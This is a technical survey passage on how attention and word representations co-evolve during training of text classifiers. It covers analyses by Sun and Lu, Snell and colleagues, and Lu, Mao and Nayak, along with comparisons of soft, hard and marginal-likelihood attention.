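B and C separate the polarity scores. B is positive for positive words, negative for negative words and close to zero for neutral ones. C is the sum of the word's own contribution, ‖e‖²·π(e), which has the same sign as B, and contributions from words with overlapping embeddings. Sun and Lu argue that near a minimum of the loss, the embeddings of two positive or two negative words have a positive dot product, and those of a positive and a negative word have a negative one. All predictive words then push C in the same direction as B.

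E raises the attention scores of predictive words whatever their label. The product of y and s_e − S is positive in both cases, because both factors are positive for a positive word in a positive text and negative for a negative word in a negative text. F is near zero at first, but Sun and Lu expect it may become positive for predictive words later. It grows once these words share a component along V, because a change in V that helps one then helps the others.

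A and D are side effects of using the same embedding to compute both attention and polarity scores, and both disappear if V and W are perpendicular. Suppose instead that V·W is positive. Training moves the embedding of "good" along W to raise its polarity score, which also raises its attention score. It moves "bad" in the opposite direction, which lowers its attention score. D thus favours one label's words over the other's, although both kinds are equally useful. A shifts the polarity scores of all predictive words in the same direction, which helps the words of one label and hurts those of the other.

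### Neutral words can lose attention

Sun and Lu state that ρ is positive for predictive words and close to zero for neutral ones. They conclude that training leaves the attention scores of neutral words more or less alone. For a neutral word with a polarity score of exactly zero, however, the formula becomes

ρ(e) = −Σ r·α_j·yS

If the classifier gets a text right, yS equals |S|, so each occurrence in that text contributes −r·α_j·|S|. Only texts that the classifier gets wrong contribute positive amounts. A neutral word is equally common under both labels, so its contributions to π cancel, but its contributions to ρ do not, because S changes sign along with y.

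In the earlier set of four reviews ("good film", "good plot", "bad film" and "bad plot"), "good" has a polarity score of about 0.2 at τ = 0.1, "bad" has −0.2 and "film" has 0. The sentence scores are 0.1 and −0.1, and r is 0.475. "Film" has ρ = −2 × 0.475 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.0475, and "good" has ρ = +0.0475. If attention scores were free parameters, the score of "film" would fall at the same rate as the score of "good" rose.

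In any training set, the free-score rates add up to zero within each text, so the values of ρ add up to zero over the whole vocabulary. If ρ is positive for predictive words, its values for the remaining words must add up to an equally large negative number.

In long texts, that total is spread over many words. In a 20-word text with one predictive word and uniform attention, each neutral position loses one nineteenth of what the predictive word gains. But these small losses add up for common words, which occur in many texts. Suppose every text is like this one and all predictive words have polarity scores of the same size. If "the" occurs once in every text and "superb" in one text out of a hundred, the attention score of "the" falls about five times as fast as the score of "superb" rises.

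The losses are largest when the classifier is moderately confident. For a correctly classified text, r·|S| is zero at S = 0, peaks at 0.28 when the correct label has a probability of 78%, and shrinks again as the remaining error disappears. In Sun and Lu's trained model, all three words of "is this progress" had negative attention scores, which fits this corrected account better than the original one. The corrected account also strengthens their main conclusion, because lowering the score of "the" moves attention to "superb", just as raising the score of "superb" does.

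### The scaling factor

Of the six terms, B and C do not contain λ directly, A and D shrink as 1/λ, and E and F shrink as 1/λ². A small λ makes A large compared with B and C, so the polarity scores may no longer separate cleanly. A large λ makes D large compared with E and F, so attention may favour one label's words. Raising λ from 10 to 100 makes D ten times as large relative to E, if everything else is equal. Sun and Lu therefore recommend a moderate λ or some way of controlling V·W.

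An initial imbalance can also grow during training. If V·W is slightly positive, positive words gain higher attention scores than negative ones, meaning their embeddings point more towards V. W moves towards the embeddings of positive words and away from those of negative words, so V·W increases further. The random starting values can therefore affect which label's words get higher attention scores.

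To test their analysis, Sun and Lu trained classifiers on SST, IMDB and two sets of 20 Newsgroups posts, with 100-dimensional embeddings and values of λ from 0.001 to 10,000. After training, they used label frequencies to pick out clearly positive, clearly negative and neutral words, then compared the words' scores. The classifiers were trained on all words, but the comparison leaves out rare words and the many words that are only moderately associated with one label.

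At λ = 10, a standard choice because it is the square root of the number of dimensions, the scores mostly followed the predictions. On all three two-label datasets, positive words generally had positive polarity scores, negative words had negative ones, and neutral words had scores near zero. Both kinds of predictive words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. On SST, however, negative words had higher attention scores than positive ones, which D would produce if V·W were negative.

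This imbalance on SST was much stronger at λ = 100, where positive words had lower attention scores than neutral words, the opposite of what a reader would expect. When Sun and Lu added a penalty that kept V·W small, positive and negative words both generally had higher attention scores than neutral words, even with a large λ. This is good evidence that D caused the imbalance, because D depends on V·W. The penalty did not noticeably improve accuracy.

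Sun and Lu report results from a single random start for each model, although they say other starts gave similar patterns. V·W can develop differently from one start to the next, so results from several starts would have shown how often attention ends up favouring one label.

### Why accuracy survives almost uniform attention

Very small values of λ ruined the basic model, but very large ones did little damage:

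| λ | SST, basic | SST, LSTM | SST, additive | IMDB, basic | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 55.5% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 81.2% | 73.4% | 79.5% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% |

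Dividing by 0.001 multiplies every dot product by a thousand. Tiny random differences between words become large differences between attention scores, and softmax gives nearly all the weight in each text to one arbitrary word. Since α_j is a factor in both π and ρ, the other words, with weights close to zero, get almost no gradient, and the classifier learns little about them. At λ = 1 the same problem probably arises a little later, because attention reacts strongly to the first differences in polarity before they are reliable.

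With λ = 10,000, the attention scores are so close together that the classifier effectively takes a plain average, and its prediction depends only on the sign of that average. Neutral words, which have polarity scores near zero, pull the average closer to zero without changing its sign. Larger polarity scores can offset this, as in the earlier "drags" example.

The trained scores on SST show this trade-off. With λ = 10, attention scores ranged from roughly −1.5 to 2, so the most favoured word could have about 33 times the weight of the least favoured one in the same text. With λ = 100, they ranged from about −0.05 to 0.1, so the most favoured word could have only about 16% more weight. The range of polarity scores grew from about ±10 to about ±20.

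Selective attention may still help a little on short texts. On SST, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher at λ = 10 than at λ = 10,000. But each accuracy comes from one training run and has a standard error of about 0.9 points, because the test set has only 1,821 texts. On IMDB, accuracy was practically the same at both values of λ.

The LSTM version was much less sensitive to small λ. Each of its hidden states can hold information from the rest of the text, so the model may lose little by attending to one arbitrary position. The additive version, which computes attention scores with a small neural layer instead of a dot product, behaved more like the basic model, and its polarity and attention scores on SST at λ = 10 also looked similar.

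For a test with three labels, Sun and Lu used newsgroup posts about motorcycles, medicine and guns. They counted a word as predictive if a large enough share of its occurrences fell under one label. At λ = 10, predictive words again tended to have higher attention scores than neutral ones. Accuracy was 93.4% at λ = 10 and 94.5% at λ = 10,000, but 31.8% at λ = 0.001, which is no better than guessing.

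Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model. They trained all the parameters of a two-layer attention model on IMDB and Yelp reviews, then plotted each word's polarity and attention scores against its association with the labels. Polarity scores followed the direction of the association, and words more strongly associated with the labels tended to have higher attention scores.

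## Testing the two stages with a lexical probe

In a trained classifier, predictive words usually have both strong polarity scores and high attention scores, but this doesn't show which came first. Snell and colleagues therefore trained classifiers in which only one of the two could develop. Some could learn about words but had to keep their attention uniform, while others could change only their attention. The team then checked how closely each kind resembled a normally trained classifier.

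### The probe

For a two-label classifier, the lexical probe (the probability of the correct label if the classifier attended to one position only) is

β_j = σ(y·s_j)

In the negative review "the plot drags", "drags" has a polarity score of −3, so its probe is σ(3) = 0.95. "The" and "plot" have polarity scores of 0 and probes of 0.5. If the review were labeled positive, the probe of "drags" would be 0.05.

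Solving for the polarity score gives

log(β_j / (1 − β_j)) = y·s_j

The polarity score is therefore the log-odds of the probe, with the sign reversed in negative texts. Snell and colleagues omit the logarithm and equate the polarity score with the odds, β_j / (1 − β_j). For "drags", the odds are 20 and the log-odds are 3. The omission is probably a slip, since they include the logarithm in a later experiment in the same paper.

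Under uniform attention, the positions in a text differ only in their polarity scores, so the gradient rule for free attention scores raises the attention score fastest at the position with the highest probe. A normally trained classifier should therefore attend most to positions that had a high probe before attention developed.

### Three models and a measure of agreement

The first model is the LSTM classifier trained normally. The second is the same classifier with its attention fixed at uniform, and its probe is the uniform-attention probe. Both train on 4,000 batches of 32 texts. The third is the bag-of-words proxy. Snell and colleagues used the five usual datasets and a set of about 40,000 Amazon product reviews.

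Two rankings of the positions in a text agree if the top position in one is among the top 5% in the other. The agreement score is the percentage of validation texts in which this happens. The top 5% is nine positions in a 180-word review but only one in a 17-word text, where chance agreement is 1 in 17, or 5.9%. Chance agreement is even higher in shorter texts, which is why it is 8% on SST but 5% on IMDB.

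An agreement of 53% is hard to judge without knowing how similar two normally trained classifiers are. Snell and colleagues therefore train a second normal classifier from a different random start and compare its attention with that of the first at a series of checkpoints. On IMDB, the second classifier's accuracy is 87% at the first checkpoint where the agreement between the two classifiers exceeds 53%, and it rises to 90% by the end of training.

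### Results for normal attention

On every dataset, the position with the most attention in the normal classifier was among the top 5% of the uniform-attention probe more often than chance would predict:

| Dataset | Agreement between normal attention and uniform-attention probe | Chance | Accuracy of an equally similar second model | Final accuracy | Highest agreement between two normal models |
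|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 65% | 5% | 91% | 94% | above 65% |
| IMDB | 53% | 5% | 87% | 90% | above 81% |
| Amazon | 52% | 6% | 82% | 90% | 62–77% |
| AG News | 39% | 6% | 94% | 96% | 48–55% |
| SST | 20% | 8% | 78% | 84% | 25–34% |
| Yelp | 18% | 6% | 90% | 96% | above 75% |

The match is not as close as the accuracies make it look. Sun and Lu's results with almost uniform attention suggest that a classifier can be accurate before its attention has settled. On Yelp, when a second model reaches 90% accuracy, its attention may have only just passed 18% agreement with the first model's.

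The last column is a better yardstick. Snell and colleagues don't report it directly, but it follows from their other comparisons. For example, they report that the second model passes 82% agreement on IMDB when its accuracy is 89%, so the two normal models must have agreed on more than 81% of texts. The upper limits in the column assume that an asterisk in the published results marks a level the second model never passed.

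Two normal classifiers also disagree about most SST texts, so by this standard the low figure on SST isn't a failure of the probe. On AG News, the uniform-attention probe comes fairly close to matching a second normal classifier. It does not on Yelp, where normal classifiers consistently attend to the same positions, but those positions seldom score highest on the probe.

Further comparisons help to locate the problem:

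| Dataset | Uniform-attention probe and proxy | Normal attention and the same model's probe | Saliency and uniform-attention probe | Kendall correlation of normal attention with uniform-attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 41% | 63% | 65% | 0.16 |
| IMDB | 82% | 60% | 62% | 0.13 |
| Amazon | 77% | 62% | 50% | 0.15 |
| AG News | 55% | 48% | 43% | 0.26 |
| SST | 34% | 25% | 22% | 0.12 |
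| Yelp | 75% | 35% | 59% | 0.20 |

On Yelp, the uniform-attention probe matches the word-count proxy in 75% of texts, so the classifier learns about individual words as the theory predicts. The link between this knowledge and attention is weaker, since even the normal model's own probe matches its attention in only 35% of texts. One possible reason is that the LSTM passes information between neighbouring positions, so a classifier can attend to the word next to "delicious" and lose little information.

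On 20 Newsgroups, the weaker stage is instead the one from word counts to the probe. Word counts predict the top position of the uniform-attention probe in only 41% of texts, but the probe predicts attention in 65%. It does as well as the normal model's own probe (63%), even though the uniform-attention model never learned to attend to anything.

### Weaker correlations and saliency

Unlike agreement on the top position, the Kendall correlation uses the whole ranking. It is the share of position pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.13, as on IMDB, means that the rankings agree on 56% of pairs.

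Low values are partly inevitable, because most pairs are two neutral words. If a 180-word review has ten predictive words that both rankings place above all the others, and the order is otherwise random, the correlation is only about 0.11. But chance ordering of neutral words doesn't fully explain the low values. The correlation for a second normal classifier for IMDB passes 0.13 when its accuracy is just 71%, and later passes 0.33. Normal training therefore produces a fairly consistent ranking of positions, and the uniform-attention probe captures only part of it.

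Snell and colleagues also use the probe to explain why attention often correlates with saliency, a gradient-based estimate of how much each word influences the output. They find that on IMDB, the most salient word ranks in the top 5% under the uniform-attention probe in 62% of texts. They attribute the correlation to the two stages of training.

The test links saliency to attention only indirectly, because it compares saliency with the probe and not with the attention weights. Agreements of 53% and 62% imply only that the most attended and the most salient positions are both in the probe's top 5% in at least 14% of IMDB reviews, and even then they could be different words. Attention also affects saliency directly. In the model without an encoder, the gradient for a word's embedding includes the word's attention weight as a factor, so a word with almost no attention has almost no saliency,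 regardless of why it lost that attention.

### Training only the attention layer

For the reverse test, Snell and colleagues took an untrained classifier and trained only its attention layer. If attention could find predictive words without learned polarity scores, it should end up similar to normal attention.

The two agreed in 9% of texts on IMDB, 8% on Yelp, 14% on SST, 15% on Amazon, 17% on AG News and 19% on 20 Newsgroups. On every dataset, this is lower than the figure for the uniform-attention probe. The difference is large on IMDB (9% against 53%) and 20 Newsgroups (19% against 65%), but small on SST (14% against 20%).

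These results also help rule out the possibility that the normal and uniform-attention models agree because they start from the same GloVe vectors, regardless of what they learn. The frozen models presumably start from those vectors too, but they agree much less with normal attention.

Most of the figures for the frozen models are still above chance. An untrained classifier's polarity scores are random, but words with similar GloVe vectors tend to get similar scores. If hockey terms happen to start with scores of the right sign, moving attention towards them lowers the loss. This may be why the frozen models did best on the two datasets that separate topics, where whole groups of related words predict a label.

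Han and Ghoshdastidar prove a stricter version of the result for their task of detecting one symbol in a string. When there are at least three symbols, any fixed set of output weights has a target symbol for which no attention weights can bring the loss close to zero. The limit therefore applies to any method of training the attention, not only gradient descent.

They also tested the opposite case, in which attention stays fixed and only the output weights change. On three other tasks, the output weights came to point in the right direction even though the model never solved the tasks. In one of these, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and predict the symbol that followed it. Training only the output weights gave 16% accuracy, and training everything gave 100%. A model can thus learn about individual symbols under fixed attention even when that knowledge is of little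 use without selective attention.

### Choices that affect the results

Agreement between normal attention and the uniform-attention probe rises and then falls during training, and Snell and colleagues report the highest value across 22 checkpoints. They did the same for the frozen models. Choosing the highest value inflates it by chance, but this should add at most a point or two, because with 4,000 validation texts, as on IMDB, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

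The fall in agreement after the peak matters more. As training continues under uniform attention, information about predictive words spreads to the hidden states of other positions, so the probe no longer describes the word at its own position. The reported agreement therefore comes from a favourable point in training, although an early peak is consistent with a theory about early training.

Nearly all of the paper's reviewers objected to the assumption that each hidden state mainly describes its own word. In a section titled "Reasons to Reject", the reply accepts that information spreads but defends the assumption as a useful approximation, comparable to friction in engineering. The Yelp results suggest that the approximation can fail on ordinary data as well as in artificial examples.

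Snell and colleagues also left out a seventh dataset, of SMS spam, because two random starts produced largely unrelated attention weights. No probe could have predicted such weights well, so it would have been a poor test of the probe. But leaving it out hides a limit of the theory, which predicts that training should favour the same predictive words each time. They note that the messages were short, with a median of 13 words, and describe the 3,500 training texts as their smallest training set. By their own statistics, however, 20 Newsgroups has only 1,197 training texts and shows the highest agreement of all, so a small training set is not enough to explain the instability.

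The probe uses the correct label, but the attention layer receives only the text. Suppose a positive review reads "dull opening, superb ending", and the four words have polarity scores of −2, 0, 3 and 0. Their probe values are 0.12, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.5, so "dull" ranks last. But normal training tends to raise the attention scores of both positive and negative words. If the classifier attends most to "dull", the test counts this as a disagreement, even though "dull" is predictive. In other texts, using the label may increase agreement, because it keeps words that support the wrong label out of the top 5%. Ranking positions by the absolute value of their polarity scores would avoid both effects.

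### Comparing average attention with human ratings

Another approach is to average a word's attention over all the texts in which it occurs, as Sun and Lu did for the SST test set. The average weights showed the same pattern as the attention scores. Sun and Lu's comparison relies on label counts, as does that of Wu and colleagues, who plotted attention scores against the counts divided by the word's frequency to make the plots clearer. Wu and colleagues' theory of the first training step suggests that common words gain more attention than equally predictive rare ones, but their plots don't test this because they divide out frequency.

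Human ratings provide a measure of word meaning that doesn't depend on the training labels. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (Wu, Nguyen and Ong, 2020) used valence ratings for nearly 14,000 English words. About 20 volunteers had rated each word's valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is, on a scale from 1 to 9. If attention favours emotional words of both kinds, average attention should be high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle.

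Wu, Nguyen and Ong trained two transformers with six layers of attention. One sorted SST texts into five classes, and the other predicted how positive or negative speakers felt as they told stories from their lives. Since each layer mixes information from all positions, the weights in the top layer don't refer directly to words. To trace attention back to the words, they started with one unit of attention at the top, divided it among the positions in the layer below according to the attention weights, and repeated this down to the input. The method ignores the other parts of the network, including the connections that carry each position's information upwards unchanged.

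Average attention followed a U shape in both models, and the effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but weak. The reported statistics imply that the curved part of the fit explains about 2% of the variation in average attention across 2,335 words on SST, and about 6% across 660 words in the life stories. Saliency showed no clear U shape, although its correlation with attention on SST was 0.80.

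*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) proposes a simpler measure, which is how much attention falls on words in a sentiment dictionary. Such a dictionary only records whether a word expresses sentiment, so it can't distinguish "fine" from "superb". None of these comparisons can establish the order in which models learn, because they all use fully trained models.

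### Following models through training

Recent experiments have tracked word importance during training, though usually through saliency. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) trained two small pretrained transformers on each of two classification tasks for five epochs (complete passes through the data). After each epoch, Dhayalkar measured how much the saliency ranking of words had changed since the previous one. In every setting, the ranking counted as stable from the third epoch.

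This result is close to automatic. Five epochs give four measurements of change, and the ranking counts as stable once the average of two consecutive measurements is no higher than the median of all four. If the measurements are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the median is 0.25. The average of the second and third is also 0.25, so the ranking counts as stable at the third epoch. Any steadily falling sequence gives the same result.

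In a second, more informative experiment, Dhayalkar gave 80% of the training texts a made-up word that revealed the correct label. This word's share of the total saliency peaked near the third epoch, while accuracy on texts without such words remained high. For one of the models on SST, peak accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 91.2% without the planted words. The model had thus come to rely on a highly predictive word, as expected from the two-stage account. But one measurement per epoch is too coarse to separate the two stages, and saliency combines the effects of attention and polarity.

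*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) follows a much larger language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, through several stages of training after pretraining. The influence of different parts of the prompt changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the first stage. However, the analysis covers only prompts that the model failed on at step 1,000. Selecting failures at one checkpoint makes large changes soon afterwards more likely, so the timing may not hold for prompts in general.

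Han and Ghoshdastidar come closest to observing the order directly, because they track output weights and attention separately within the same training run. When the task was to detect one symbol, the output weights separated first, and the same order appeared on most of their other tasks. The exception is deciding whether two patterns, "ab" and "ba", occur an even number of times in a string. On that task the output weights lead only briefly, and attention reaches its final level first.

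## How attention and word representations reinforce each other

A word's attention weight depends on what the classifier has learned about the word, and it also affects how fast the classifier learns more, because the weight is a factor in the gradient of the word's embedding. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2021), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, analyzed this feedback for a simple task and found a formula that links a word's attention score to the length of its embedding.

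### One topic word per sentence

The task is to identify the topic of a sentence. Each sentence is a bag of m + 1 words. One is a topic word, which appears only in sentences on one topic. The other m words come at random from a large vocabulary, regardless of topic.

Each word has two vectors, an embedding, e, and a key. The classifier averages the embeddings and uses the keys only to compute attention scores. A word's score, a, is the dot product of its key and the query. Keeping the keys separate from the embeddings removes the side effects in terms A and D of Sun and Lu's model, so any remaining link between attention and embeddings must come from the training signal.

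Lu and colleagues keep the query fixed. This doesn't limit the model, because suitable keys can produce any set of attention scores from any nonzero query. Embeddings and attention scores start close to zero.

### How the two growth rates are linked

Let M be the attention-weighted average of the embeddings in a sentence, and let G be the direction in which M should move to lower the loss fastest. The classifier determines G. For simplicity, suppose the query has length 1. Leaving out a common factor for how often the topic word occurs, gradient flow gives

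de/dτ = α·G

da/dτ = α·(e − M)·G

In the first equation, a larger attention weight makes the embedding grow faster because the topic word makes up a share α of the average and so receives a share α of the correction. The second equation is the earlier rule for attention scores, with dot products in place of polarity scores. As the embedding grows along G, it exceeds the average in that direction by more, so the attention score rises faster.

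Agarwal and colleagues derive the same loop for a transformer. They show that when one position accounts for nearly all the attention to a vector, a single update lowers the loss at that position in proportion to α², where α is the attention weight. The weight is squared because it scales both how far the vector moves and how much that movement changes the weighted average. If several positions use the same vector and their errors push it in different directions, the updates partly cancel and the loop weakens.

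Since α·G appears in both equations, the first can replace it in the second:

da/dτ = (e − M)·de/dτ

The average M consists of the topic word, with weight α, and the other words, with weight 1 − α. Writing N for the average embedding of the other words gives e − M = (1 − α)(e − N). If the other words keep attention scores of zero, 1 − α equals 1/(1 + exp(a)/m), and so

(1 + exp(a)/m)·da/dτ = (e − N)·de/dτ

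The left side is the rate of change of a + exp(a)/m. If N stays constant, the right side is the rate of change of half the squared length of e − N. N is close to zero, because it averages small random vectors, and e and a start near zero too. Adding up the changes from the start of training therefore gives

‖e‖ = √(2(a + exp(a)/m − 1/m))

For a query of any other length, ‖e‖ stands for the length of the embedding multiplied by the length of the query. With m = 20, the formula gives:

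| Attention score, a | Embedding length | Attention weight, α | Embedding growth for the same G, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.27 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 0.50 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 0.88 | 18.5 |

In practice the speed-up is smaller than the last column suggests, because G shrinks as the classifier's errors shrink.

The formula has no term for the classifier because the same G drives both the word's embedding and its attention score. A different classifier would produce a different G, which would change how fast or in what direction the embedding moves. With two labels and a fixed output vector of length 1, the embedding grows along that vector, so its length equals the absolute value of the word's polarity score. A topic word with a polarity score of 1.47 or −1.47 then has an attention score of 1.

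For small values, the attention score is about half the squared length of the embedding. If the length grows at a steady rate, the score grows with the square of time, as in the earlier three-parameter classifier.

The formula is approximate because G and M vary between sentences and the derivation treats their averages as if they were independent. Lu and colleagues show that this error vanishes as the starting embeddings shrink. The derivation also makes a stronger assumption, that the other words' embeddings and attention scores hardly change during training.

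### Where the feedback leads

Lu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed linear classifier, the model ends up attending to the topic word in every sentence and its training loss approaches zero. The classifier needs one output vector per topic, and these vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

For such a classifier, no finite average M brings the loss to zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing M further out. The other words' embeddings barely change, so only the topic words' embeddings can move M. Their lengths grow without limit, and by the formula so do their attention scores. On this task, the feedback therefore rules out uniform attention with ever larger polarity scores. The published proof is only a sketch, and it relies on the other words' embeddings barely changing throughout training. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for embeddings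 that train for one step and then stay fixed.

### Tests on artificial sentences

Lu and colleagues generated 800 training sentences and 200 test sentences on four topics. Each topic had two topic words, and each sentence contained 20 other words from a vocabulary of 5,000. They trained three models with the same attention layer but different classifiers: a fixed linear one, a trainable linear one and a trainable one with two layers. After 5,000 epochs, all three had a training loss near zero and classified every test sentence correctly. In five runs of each model, the attention score and embedding length of a randomly chosen topic word followed the predicted curve.

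The other words barely changed, as the derivation assumes, but the task's design made this almost certain. Each topic word occurs in about 100 training sentences, while each of the other words occurs only about three times. If a topic word's attention score rises by 3, the earlier rule for free attention scores predicts that each other word's score will fall by only about 0.005. The assumption is less likely to hold for real reviews, where neutral words such as "the" are very common.

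The simpler the classifier, the higher the topic words' attention scores and the longer their embeddings. Lu and colleagues explain that a more flexible classifier can correct more of the errors itself, which leaves a weaker gradient for the attention layer. For tasks that mostly depend on choosing the right word, they suggest using a simple classifier or freezing the classifier early in training. But all three models trained for the same number of epochs, so the experiment can't show whether a flexible classifier permanently limits attention to topic words or only slows its growth.

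To test the feedback, they compared the model with the trainable linear classifier to two restricted versions, one with frozen attention scores and one with frozen embeddings. The loss fell fastest in the full model, which converged after about 1,000 epochs. Until then, its topic-word embeddings grew faster than those in the version with frozen scores, and its attention scores rose faster than those in the version with frozen embeddings. All three versions eventually reached 100% test accuracy, so on this task the feedback sped up learning but did not make the final classifier more accurate.

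The link also held when the model was changed. With a trainable query, words with longer embeddings still had higher attention scores. The relationship matched the formula more closely when the query started out longer, because training then changed the query relatively little. Lu and colleagues also added layers before the attention layer to combine each pair of neighbouring words, and made particular word pairs indicate the topic. The pairs' attention scores and embedding lengths again increased together, and test accuracy was 99.89%.

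Yao and colleagues observed this feedback in a self-attention model. Each sequence contained one number from 11 to 20 among numbers from 21 to 60, and the label depended on whether the smaller number was odd or even. Attention to the irrelevant numbers soon fell to nearly zero, and their embeddings almost stopped changing. The embeddings of the relevant numbers grew much faster.

### When the two hold each other back

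The loop can also run in reverse. If a topic word's random starting embedding points away from G, the word initially supports the correct topic less than the other words do. Its attention score falls, the smaller attention weight slows the embedding's updates, and the embedding may even shrink at first.

This phase ends on its own, because the embedding keeps moving along G as long as its weight is above zero. At about epoch 370 in one run by Lu and colleagues, the embedding of a topic word started to grow faster than it did with frozen scores. Topic words recover quickly because they occur often, and a rare predictive word would take longer.

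The derivation also shows that a small initial error does little harm. If the embedding starts a distance of 0.3 in the wrong direction, the attention score falls to about −0.04 before it recovers, which lowers the attention weight from 0.048 to 0.046. The drop grows roughly with the square of that distance, which is why attention could not recover in the earlier example with polarity scores of 10 and −10.

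### Words that leave the curve

Real sentences have no designated topic words. Lu and colleagues trained the models with linear classifiers on the two-label (SST2) and five-label (SST5) versions of SST. Test accuracy on SST2 was 76.7% with the fixed classifier and 79.6% with the trainable one; on SST5, accuracy was 38.5% and 40.5%. Most of the 50 words with the highest attention scores, including "stupid" and "worst", stayed close to the predicted curve.

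The exceptions on SST2 came in pairs, such as "best" and "powerful". "Best" occurs in 128 training texts, of which 103 are positive. "Powerful" occurs in only 36, all of them positive. The surplus of positive texts is 78 for "best" and 36 for "powerful", so "best" should gain polarity about twice as fast at first. Its embedding initially grew faster, its attention score rose, and the extra attention sped up its growth.

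The 25 negative texts eventually slow the growth of the embedding for "best". As the classifier becomes confident about the positive texts, their gradients shrink, while the gradients from the negative texts continue to oppose that growth. "Powerful" has no such opposing gradients, so its embedding catches up. In a text that contains both words, "best" then supports the positive label less than the words around it, so its attention score falls even though its embedding is still growing slowly.

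The formula fails here because N is no longer constant or close to zero. The neighbours of "powerful" include words like "best" that the classifier has already learned, so part of the length of the embedding for "powerful" only makes up the difference. The attention score of "powerful" is therefore lower than the formula predicts from that length.

To see whether this was typical, Lu and colleagues tracked the word with the highest attention score in each training text. They measured the word's purity, the difference between the shares of positive and negative texts among those that contain it. "Best" has a purity of 0.61 and "powerful" has a purity of 1. During training, the average purity of the top-scoring words rose and their average frequency fell.

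The start of this trend is weak evidence because the analysis picks a word at random when all scores are equal, and a random word in a text is usually common and neutral. Rare words can also have high purity by chance. The change from "best" to "powerful" is better evidence because both words have known counts and are followed through training.

### Averaging words or choosing one

So far, the classifier has always received an average of the words, which is called soft attention. Hard attention instead picks one position at random, using the attention weights as probabilities, and classifies that position alone. Training minimises the expected loss. A third method uses the marginal likelihood loss. It runs the classifier on every position separately, averages the probabilities of the correct label using the attention weights, and takes the negative logarithm of the result. *Latent Alignment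 and Variational Attention* (2018) explains that hard attention maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood.

For the negative review "the plot drags", with polarity scores of 0, 0 and −3 and uniform attention, the loss is 0.31 with soft attention, 0.43 with marginal likelihood and 0.48 with hard attention. The last two are higher because "the" and "plot" cannot predict the label on their own. Even if "drags" had an extremely negative polarity score and half of the attention, the loss could not fall below 0.29 with marginal likelihood or 0.35 with hard attention, but it could approach 0 with soft attention.

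Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, examined how this affects the feedback. In their simplest model, the word vectors are fixed and the classifier's weights change, so the loop runs between attention and the classifier. For two labels, their equations give the following growth rates for the attention score of a predictive word with a polarity score of 6 in a positive text, if all other words are neutral (a common factor of one half is left out):

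| Weight of the predictive word | Soft | Hard | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.173 | 0.166 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.047 |

Soft attention has the strongest feedback while attention is spread out, but the feedback fades once the average is good enough to predict the label. With hard attention, the feedback starts slowly but persists, because any attention on a neutral word still adds to the loss. The feedback from marginal likelihood falls between the two both early and late in training. In simulations of the simple model, marginal likelihood converged fastest overall, while hard attention ended with the highest attention scores.

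Lu and colleagues' formula holds only for soft attention, because it requires the classifier's only input to be the average. At a polarity score of 3 and the same attention weight, a small increase in polarity comes with about 4.5 times as much growth in the attention score under hard attention as under soft attention, and about 3.3 times as much with marginal likelihood.

Marginal likelihood can require a lot of computation because it needs a separate prediction for every possible choice. A five-word image caption with 196 image regions to choose from at each word has 196⁵ combinations. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore propose a hybrid that starts with soft attention and later switches to hard attention.

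All four methods had equal computing time. In the image tasks, each input combined several small pictures from CIFAR-10, only one of which determined the label. The text task used HateXplain, a set of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, in which marked passages explain the label. The first percentage in each cell is the share of test cases in which the model gave high values to both the correct label and the relevant part of the input. The second is accuracy.

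| Task | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 pictures | 37% / 75% | 38% / 63% | 59% / 77% | 62% / 78% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pictures | 24% / 65% | 2% / 42% | 38% / 66% | 47% / 71% |
| HateXplain, plain embeddings | 5% / 52% | 3% / 54% | 22% / 55% | 23% / 55% |
| HateXplain, self-attention | 9% / 50% | 23% / 50% | 25% / 49% | 19% / 45% |

The drop for hard attention with 20 pictures is consistent with its slow start, because the relevant picture begins with only 5% of the attention. The advantage of marginal likelihood is less general. On similar tasks with pictures from CIFAR-100, soft attention had the highest accuracy and directed attention to the relevant picture about as well. On HateXplain, the hybrid clearly improved attention when the model used plain embeddings, but with a self-attention layer underneath, it was barely better than hard attention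 alone.

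## Where attention settles after long training

Attention scores do not naturally settle at fixed values, because softmax gives every word some weight at any finite score. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss slightly by shifting attention from less useful words to a predictive one, and the query V tends to keep growing for as long as training continues. Making V ten times longer multiplies every difference between attention scores by ten, which concentrates attention without changing how the words rank by score. The direction of V sets that ranking, and so determines which word in each text ends up with nearly all of the attention.

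### The max-margin direction

Suppose a query direction gives one word in each text the highest attention score. The margin of that direction is the smallest gap in score between that word and any other word in the same text, across all training texts, for a query of length 1. The max-margin direction makes this gap as large as possible. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, use the same principle to draw a boundary between two classes.

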